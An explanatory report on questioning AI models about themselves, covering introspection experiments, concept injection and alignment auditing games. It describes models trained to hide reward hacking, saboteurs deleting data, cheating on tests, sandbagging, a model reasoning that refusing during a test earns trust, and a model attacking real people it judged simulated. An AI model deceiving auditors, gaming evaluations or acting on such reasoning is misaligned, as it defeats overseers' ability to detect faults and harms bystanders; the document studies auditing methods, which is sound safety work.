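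The first experiment is the most worrying for anyone who relies on interventions, because removing a transistor is an intervention, yet it showed only that something had stopped working. The Othello experiment was a stricter test, since the researchers had to predict which moves would become legal and then check them. In an equivalent experiment on the chip, researchers would change a number stored in one of its registers and predict the resulting sum. But they would already need to suspect that the chip adds numbers and know where it stores them.

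A microprocessor differs from both a brain and a trained network, so a method that fails on one might work on another. Jonas and Kording accept that the differences are large, but argue that many of them should make the chip easier to study, since it has only one kind of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts. They recommend trying methods first on complex systems whose workings are known.

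Othello-GPT partly meets this standard. The researchers could calculate the true board after every move, so they could check the probe's answers. But they had no independent account of how the network worked out the board, so they could not have checked an explanation of that. AlphaZero's new chess concepts could be checked only against the play of a student program and four grandmasters. Researchers who study language models have begun to create known answers themselves, by training a secret into a model or injecting a concept into its activations and then checking whether anyone, including the model, can find it.

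## Asking language models about their own internal states

Unlike AlphaZero, language models are trained on many accounts of how people think and feel. If you ask one whether it is in pain, it can answer yes or no in fluent English without drawing on its own internal states.

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) describes a second influence on such answers. After learning from text, many models are trained further on people's ratings of their responses, and raters may reward a model for claiming feelings or for denying them. Perez and Long therefore gave no weight to what the models of the time said about their own pain or desires, though they hoped that better training could change this.

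### What would count as a belief

It makes sense to ask a model what it believes only if it has something like beliefs. You can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. This test is hard to apply to a language model, which can't collect the money and may not want it.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model for a marker that separates the statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. The better the marker meets four standards, the more reason there is to call it a belief:

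- **Accuracy.** The marker is usually right about well-established facts that the model should have learned.
- **Coherence.** If "Paris is in France" counts as true, "Paris is not in France" counts as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read the marker in the same way whether a sentence is about cities, numbers or job applicants.
- **Use.** The model relies on the marker when it produces text. If researchers switch "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

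A marker can meet one standard without being a belief. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were good at distinguishing true sentences from false ones, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were detecting something that correlated with truth only in simple affirmative sentences. A probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would also give fairly consistent answers, so coherence isn't enough either.

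The standard of use requires the same kind of intervention as the Othello experiment. The rules of Othello determine what should change, but this is harder to predict for a language model because nobody knows everything it does with its beliefs. For example, a model trying to deceive people would benefit from true beliefs just as an honest one would, but it would write different things.

None of these standards involves asking the model anything. They would give an interrogator an independent reading to compare with its answers.

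### Starting with questions that have known answers

Perez and Long would train models to answer questions about themselves, in three stages:

1. Train the model on questions whose answers people already know, such as whether it can take images as input, whether it can use the internet and how accurately it answers questions on a given topic.
2. Test it on kinds of question about itself that it has not practised.
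3. If it does well, ask about pain, desires and consciousness. Include leading questions in both directions, such as "You're conscious, right?" and "You aren't conscious, right?"

The proposal also includes a control, a second copy of the model that gets similar training but on questions about the world instead of itself. For example, it learns the average accuracy on SAT maths questions rather than its own accuracy. Suppose both copies are asked whether they have desires, and the first answers "yes" 60% of the time and the second 55%. Learning about itself has then changed the first copy's answer very little, so most of its "yes" answers must come from something else, such as imitation.

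The third stage is the plan's weak point. Success on unfamiliar questions about image inputs or accuracy would show that the training generalises to some extent, but nobody can check whether it generalises to questions about pain. Perez and Long say they are not confident the plan would work, and they note that the training might alter the states they want to study.

### How strict a definition of introspection should be

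Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection requires only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If they read it and correctly report a fever, their report is accurate and their fever caused it, but they haven't introspected, because anybody could have read the thermometer.

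Song and colleagues require introspection to give a model an advantage over outsiders in judging its own states, which philosophers call **privileged access**. They repeated Comșa and Shanahan's test, in which a model writes a sentence and judges from it whether its sampling temperature, the setting for randomness, is high or low. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs, creatures from a video game. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models judged temperature no better than chance, and they were no better at judging their own than another model's.

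Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access is not enough for introspection. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number exceeds a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on a state that outsiders can't see, but the program would have no representation of itself.

| Proposed by | What a self-report needs to count as introspection |
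|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | It is accurate, and a causal process links it to the state. |
| Song and colleagues | The model learns about the state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computing or less. |
| Lindsey | It is accurate, depends on the state, does not come from reading the model's own output, and rests on an internal recognition of the state. |
| Singh and colleagues | It uses information that is not available from the input, and the model represents facts about its own processing. |

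Lindsey's last requirement excludes a case in which researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" as it normally would and finishes with "love", without first recognising anything about itself.

Privileged access matters to an interrogator only when nobody else can easily get the information. The last requirement on Singh and colleagues' list matters mainly to people who want to know whether a model is self-aware in some richer sense.

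### Predicting its own behaviour

A model with privileged access to its own internal states should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has learned from the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models on 30,000 questions about what they would do. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on unfamiliar sets of tasks.

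Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how it now behaved. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept describing its old behaviour.

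The ability was narrow, however. Before the special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Even afterwards, they could not predict things that depended on a long response, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model silently works out its answer and then reads off the second letter, which would be impossible with a whole story. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", a weakness that would matter much more to an interrogator than how well it predicts second letters. It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o.

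A model might also predict itself well just because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by including models that differed only in the random numbers they started training with. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own internal probabilities better than those of a model that differs from it only in this way.

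"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect, on pairs of sentences that differed in grammar. For each pair, the researchers measured which sentence the model gave a higher probability, then asked it which was better English. The models usually answered correctly, but their answers were only weakly related to their own probabilities. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from its similarity to other models. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result.

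This is good evidence against privileged access in this area, but the questions were about English rather than about the models themselves. A model asked whether a sentence is grammatical may answer from what its training data says about grammar, without needing to draw on its own probabilities. The models also were not trained to predict their own behavior, unlike those in Binder and colleagues' study.

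*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and the other model's. Training made the predictions much more accurate, but neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. Both models are small, and GPT-3.5, the weakest model that Binder and colleagues tested in 2024, had an advantage of less than one percentage point. Privileged access may therefore require a larger model.

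Some apparent successes did not require privileged access. In one type of test, a model sees sentences with labels that researchers derived from its own activations, then must label new sentences the same way. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model or better. When they made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

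### Planting a thought

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, avoided this problem by putting something into the model that was not in its input. His method, *concept injection*, works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about a particular word, such as "dust".
2. Subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents dust.
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it.
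4. Add the pattern to its activations in some trials but not in others.
5. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it had detected something before it mentioned the word, and named the right concept. A model that mentioned dust first, for example, could have inferred from its own words that something was wrong.

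Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time when the injection had the best strength and location. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released versions of Claude never reported an injected thought. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below 20%.

Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say "yes". He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often.

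The model sometimes failed to report an injected concept that still influenced its response. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could take over the response completely. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" said that fruit and vegetables were good for it.

The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected something and named it. The model often added that the thought felt intense or unnatural, but it may have made up those details.

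### What held up in 2026

Outside researchers can't alter the activations of Anthropic's models, so they repeated the experiment on open ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the most detailed results, mainly from Google's Gemma3-27B. The table includes Lindsey's result for comparison.

| Model | Detected an injection | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
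| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% or more | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-27B before further training | about 40% | – | 42.3% |

The last row shows why false alarms matter. Before its further training, Gemma said "yes" about as often without an injection as with one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. Another model, OLMo, first became able to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. Training it only to copy good responses did not produce this ability.

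Further training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma detected nearly six times as many injections, but it also raised some false alarms. They found internal features that produce "no" by default and others that suppress those features when something unusual happens.

This affects how much evidence an answer provides. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an injection. A "no" from the ordinary Gemma lowers that only to about 47%, because the model misses nearly nine injections in ten. Its "yes" is much stronger evidence. When its tendency to refuse is removed, a "no" lowers the chance to 28%, and a "yes" raises it to 90%.

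Models are worse at naming an injected concept than at detecting it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in a Qwen model and a Llama model. Both often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but Qwen had only 30 such trials, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that largely separate parts of the network handle detection and naming, which may explain the difference.

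*Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during an early part of the conversation and stopped before asking about them. The model could still detect them, so it must have used traces left by its earlier processing. The prompt had a large effect on the results. Adding a document about introspection helped the Qwen model but lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%.

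Very small models may not be able to detect injections at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this accounted for the whole apparent effect. Lindsey had ruled out this explanation for Claude Opus 4.1, so the criticism doesn't apply to his result.

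Singh and colleagues make a more general criticism. In Lindsey's experiment, an injection was the only unusual thing that happened, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would do just as well as one that could detect tampering with its activations. Singh and colleagues added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even after the researchers told them to distinguish the prompt's effects from injections.

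*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed the model's internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and its results support the claim that those states cause the model's reports. This does not conflict with Singh and colleagues' finding. Large enough models can sometimes detect something unusual in their internal states, but they are poor at identifying it or its source. No experiment has yet shown that they monitor their own states in the stronger sense that Singh and colleagues require.

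### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

In another experiment, Lindsey gave Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then put a random, unrelated word such as "bread" into its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant it if he had injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, but not if he injected the concept afterwards. Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states. Claude also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, although Lindsey had put it there.

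Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Researchers can test whether that record is accurate by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint in favour of one option. If the answer changes, the hint made the difference, and an accurate account should include it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes models that followed a hint and then invented a derivation to support the answer. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question could also change a model's answer without the model mentioning the order in its explanation. Other models corrected mistakes internally but left them in the written reasoning.

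*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests why a language model may describe its own reasoning inaccurately. Training rewards the model for reaching the right answer but not for accurately describing how it got there, and it can often reach that answer without following the steps it writes down.

A model's reasoning can also stay nearly the same when its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, and found that the step-by-step reasoning remained very similar. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer, but two of the others had six cases or fewer, too few to judge.

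Explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helped another model predict what the first model would do next, and helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. A model that can read its own private reasoning has an obvious advantage in explaining its answers, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, had an advantage too.

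This is compatible with the hint experiments. A model's explanation that it recommended a cheap laptop because you mentioned your budget may correctly indicate that it usually takes budgets into account, even if the order of the options determined this recommendation. GPT-5's account of how it distinguished human answers from its own was similarly mixed.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a way to check a model's explanation of a decision without relying on the explanation's content. If the explanation really describes the decision, the parts of the network that produce it should overlap with the parts that made the decision. Claude's claim that it carried the one would presumably have failed this test.

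### What to ask a model now

It is reasonable to ask a model about things its developer has documented, such as what kinds of input it accepts. The answer may come from training rather than introspection, but that doesn't matter if you only want the fact and can check it.

A model's answers about how it tends to behave are a poor guide to what it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do various things, then measured what they did. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04 when the models had only a general description of the behaviour. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Models that saw records of their own past behaviour reached 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when predicting their behaviour from the same records. Testing a model, or giving its records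 to another model, is therefore a better way to learn how it behaves than asking it.

A model's explanation of an answer can suggest what to test. If the explanation for a recommendation includes the user's budget as a factor, a tester can ask again without mentioning the budget. If the recommendation stays the same, the budget was not decisive.

Asking a model to hold something in mind and report it later makes sense only if the model has somewhere to store it. ChatGPT Voice probably did not in the number-guessing games.

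Questions about feelings are the least suitable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models described their own state differently when researchers reframed a situation, even though that state, as far as it affected their work, stayed the same. A "yes" may therefore reflect the wording of the question.

A model's denial that it has an internal state is no more reliable than its claim to have one. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) tested language models by injecting an activation pattern associated with pain. The injection changed how the models behaved, though this does not show that they felt anything, and a probe could still read the pattern at the point where they formed their answers. A model could be trained to name the pattern without error. Without that training, the models reported it no more often than in comparable control trials, apart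 from a single excess of 2.2 percentage points.

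## Questioning models that were given a known secret

Nobody can check a model's denial that it is in pain. But when researchers train a secret into a model, they know the true answer and can see whether other people or programs find it. This tests the questioning more than the model. An investigator who misses a planted secret should not be trusted to conclude that an ordinary model has none.

Jonas and Kording similarly tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understood. Concept injection also plants a known answer, but only briefly, in a model's activations. The secrets in this section are in the weights, so the model has something stable to report. Its makers have also trained it to misreport the secret, or at least to withhold it.

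### The hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model with a hidden problem and other teams try to find it. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They also trained the model to conceal this objective from people who tried to extract it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

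That is encouraging, but with only four teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. More games would narrow the range, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people can't play again because they already know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce, and some are better than others.

The company therefore built a language model to play instead. This investigator can chat with the target, search its training data and examine its internals. Every copy starts without knowing the answer, so researchers can run the same game as often as they like. In one investigation, the investigator found signs in the target's internals that it recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the target.

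A single investigator found the hidden objective 13% of the time and tended to stick with an early idea. When many copies worked in parallel and the system pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The improvement may come mostly from having more attempts, since four independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success about 43% of the time. However, the system still had to pick out the right answer.

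Winning depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internals, and an outside interrogator usually can't do either. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test. This contamination may have made the results look better than they would on a new game.

### Hiding a single fact

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave models simpler things to hide. One type of model hints at a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another obeys an instruction written in code but won't reveal it. A third gives advice that fits the user's gender while denying that it knows the user's gender.

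The secret word appeared nowhere in the first model's training data. The model learned from 300 conversations full of hints about the word and had to infer what they had in common. To check that it had done so, the researchers let it give hints about any word. It chose the secret word about as reliably as a copy of the original model that had been told the word.

A smaller language model then played the auditor and tried to guess the secret. Direct questions rarely helped when the model refused to answer, because a refusal contains no information about the secret. The most successful methods had the model continue a text that somebody else had begun instead of answering a question. With these methods, the auditor identified the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, although random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The methods worked much less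 well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word.

Reading the model's activations helped less. A model can refuse a question without using the secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no trace of it. The readings were more useful when the model was giving hints or advice as usual, because it then had to use the secret. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the models before the extra training. Those readings didn't help the auditor, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

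### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single hidden objective and a few hidden facts can't show which methods work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, are visible in almost any conversation, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain circumstances.

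Half the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour while the rest were ordinary. The other models learned it from descriptions alone, in 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way.

At this stage, the models often confessed when asked directly. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained them to resist such questions. Some models were trained only to imitate replies that did not reveal their behaviour, while for others the training also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging confessions produced 56 models.

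The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model decided whether any of them was right. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

| What the investigator could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the target continue many plain texts | 58.0% |
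| Chat, and a helper that has the target write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the target finish many replies already begun | 51.6% |
| Chat, and records of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The models rarely confessed, so ordinary chat worked mainly when their replies showed the behaviour. For example, the investigator recognised the models that cared strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs.

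The helper, another language model that writes a varied set of prompts and collects the results, made a large difference. Without it, the investigator did no better with the same three techniques than with chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never tried it.

How a model had learned its behaviour mattered even more than the tool. Having the target continue plain texts revealed the secret more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents. The overall rate was 58% and the two halves of the collection are the same size, so the rate for models trained on conversations works out to only about 31%. The technique probably works so well on models trained on documents because it makes them write more documents. On the hardest quarter of the models, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing, no tool beat ordinary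 chat by more than about two percentage points.

Tools that read or change the target's activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest quarter, but slightly lowered it on models whose training had penalised confessions. Anthropic earlier found that examining the internals was a key to winning, which seems to conflict with this result, but that finding came from one hidden objective, and the investigator could also search the training data. How much a tool helps may vary greatly from one secret to another.

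Pushing the target towards honesty hurt the investigation, because it often made the target report faults it did not have, and the investigator then wasted time on false leads.

The investigator sometimes missed the secret even with good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gives the answers the tests expect. A tool that reads activations picked up features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

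All 56 models have a secret, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report a secret in a model that has none. The scoring further obscures false positives, because a run counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong.

### An audit with innocent models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of an internal version of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two innocent models that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, either with each model or across the set. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to study the results.

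The researcher identified all five models correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do that about 3% of the time. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

The automated auditor's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left it out when it summarised thousands of them. Many of the conversations showed other bad behaviour, even from the innocent models, which behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic releases. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

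Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so their result shows that this kind of audit can catch a model that sabotages openly. That is a much easier task than the ones in AuditBench.

### Asking a second model about the first

When a model may misreport its secret, an investigator can question a second model that has access to the first one's activations. An **activation oracle** is a copy of a language model with extra training to answer ordinary-language questions about activations, such as what word the first model is hiding. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes tests of this kind, including the secret-word game. The oracles' training included no activations from models trained to keep a secret, so they could not have learned from it what a hidden word usually looks like.

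Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they know, including what hidden instructions a model received and which words came just before or after a given point in a text. A **natural language autoencoder** needs fewer known answers. It consists of two models:

activations → *first model* → description in words → *second model* → reconstructed activations

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that training brings the reconstruction as close as possible to the original activations. A good description should therefore contain much of the information in the activations, but it can include false statements and still allow a good reconstruction.

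Both tools could appear to read a model's secrets without doing so. Activations contain traces of the text the model is processing, so an oracle might reconstruct that text and base its answer on it, as anyone with a transcript could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate and also reports that they make things up and give vague answers.

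*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this problem by giving the same text to three models with different secret words. A tool that only reconstructed the text would give the same answer for all three. The tool named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Even in the worst case (12% against 2.8%), naming a word at one position multiplies the odds that it is the secret by about four, which would raise a 50% probability to about 81%.

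When the tool doesn't mention a secret, that is much weaker evidence, because the tool misses even a real secret at most positions. Further training can also make an oracle unable to report a particular concept, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders could reveal hidden knowledge and detect when a hint had misled a model or the model had made something up. Performance on every test improved early in training, but further training made some results worse.

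Activation oracles were among the best of AuditBench's tools for working with a model's internals. In one of the easier models, they helped the investigator find a bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. But across the whole benchmark, they did worse than the tools that had the target model continue many different texts.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results on AuditBench than any of these methods. An introspection adapter is a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The researchers trained it on models with known behaviours and used it on models with different ones, including some whose training had discouraged confessions. This resembles Perez and Long's plan, except that researchers can also check the final answers.

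### Are planted secrets like real ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a trait planted on purpose may differ from one that develops in ordinary training, and could be easier to find. Researchers usually plant a secret through brief training on a narrow subject, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training leaves obvious signs in the activations. The study covered 33 models, including six with secret words.

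Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft of their study, where tools that read activations were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. After they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat during training, those tools became largely ineffective when the auditor asked about the word directly. The tools had apparently been detecting a side effect of the training.

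Planted secrets could also be harder to find than real traits. Ordinary training doesn't usually penalize a model for admitting a particular habit, and AuditBench's models confessed readily before their training included such penalties. But a trait that develops over long and varied training may be spread more widely through the network, which would make it harder to read from the activations.

One reply is to plant secrets in many different ways and see which methods for finding them keep working, as AuditBench does. A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known fault so that they can study it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether such models' activations and written reasoning look natural, as well as whether the models have the intended fault. It also cites a finding that conclusions from these models depend strongly and unpredictably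 on the training method. A success rate measured with one training method therefore may not hold for models trained differently.

Auditing methods tested on planted traits also find traits that nobody planted. Anthropic used its automated auditors on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it, and they helped uncover several unexpected behaviours, including a pattern the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody knows how many natural traits they missed. Misses can be counted when the traits are planted, and in that case one of the auditors found seven out of ten.

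Planted secrets are therefore more useful for comparing and rejecting methods than for estimating how well a method will do on a new model. If a method can't find a secret that left obvious traces, it probably won't find a subtler one. Finding the obvious secret is much weaker evidence that the method will find subtler ones.

### When the model recognises the test

A more capable model can make questioning less reliable, because it may notice that it is in a test and act on that. In a test conversation from Treutlein's audit, someone pressed one of the saboteurs to release an AI model without permission. It refused, which looked like good behaviour, but its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and considered that, if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust. The auditor could see this only because nobody had trained the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning.

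During automated audits, Anthropic examines the internals of its released models for signs that they recognise a test. In 43% of the conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can work out how far to adjust the audit's results.

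A model that recognizes it is being tested could look more honest than it is. In tests by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of tasks designed to tempt it, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. From this, peralice tentatively concludes that the new model is mainly better at spotting artificial traps.

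A capable model might also do badly on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The British government's AI Security Institute tested ten ways of detecting this in a 2025 auditing game. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the models' inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify the ones that were underperforming. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

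Models can also think they are in a test when the people they affect are real. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An interrogator could therefore have asked whether an attack would harm real people and received a correct answer, but still not have known whether the model would attack.

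## Scales of general intelligence and the 2026 dispute over the human level

A model can win unfamiliar games and prove theorems yet still lose track of a five-digit number, so no single test can settle whether machines have reached the human level. Some researchers and forecasters have therefore drawn up scales that combine many abilities and include steps below the human level. In February 2026, four academics assessed the evidence as a whole without using a scale and concluded that machines had already reached that level.

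### Four ways to keep score

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict when a single system would manage a set of tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. According to The Decoder, the tasks include solving the maths section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must also be able to explain how it works.

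The other requirements are a version of the Turing test and a set of Winograd schemas. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three requirements as met in February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test and GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas. But the question requires one system to meet every requirement, so passes by different models can't be combined.

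In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected success in 2050. Their estimate later moved to 2042, then to January 2026, and by October 2025 it was October 2027. A year later, the question was still open and the median forecast was 3 September 2027. Machines had gone from scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to beating it during that year, but the forecast had moved only six weeks earlier. Perhaps the forecasters were mostly waiting for someone to test one model on all the tasks.

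Judges could interpret the demand for an explanation as requiring only one that makes sense, which current models can easily provide, or one that is true. Claude's story about carrying the one would fail the second requirement, but judges who had only Claude's words would not know that.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, which rate a system by how well it performs and whether it is narrow or general. The scale has five levels for AI systems and one below them for systems with no AI.

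| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as 50% of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a general system has to meet the Competent standard on most tasks, so it could still fail some. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ranks as Virtuoso, but only as a narrow system. The language models of 2024 ranked only as Emerging.

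That rating is now out of date, but it is hard to replace. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure human skill for comparison. Without those details, people could reasonably disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra is Competent or Expert. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think "narrow or general" is too crude and propose five grades of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the choice of benchmarks and any later revisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which is a conflict of interest.

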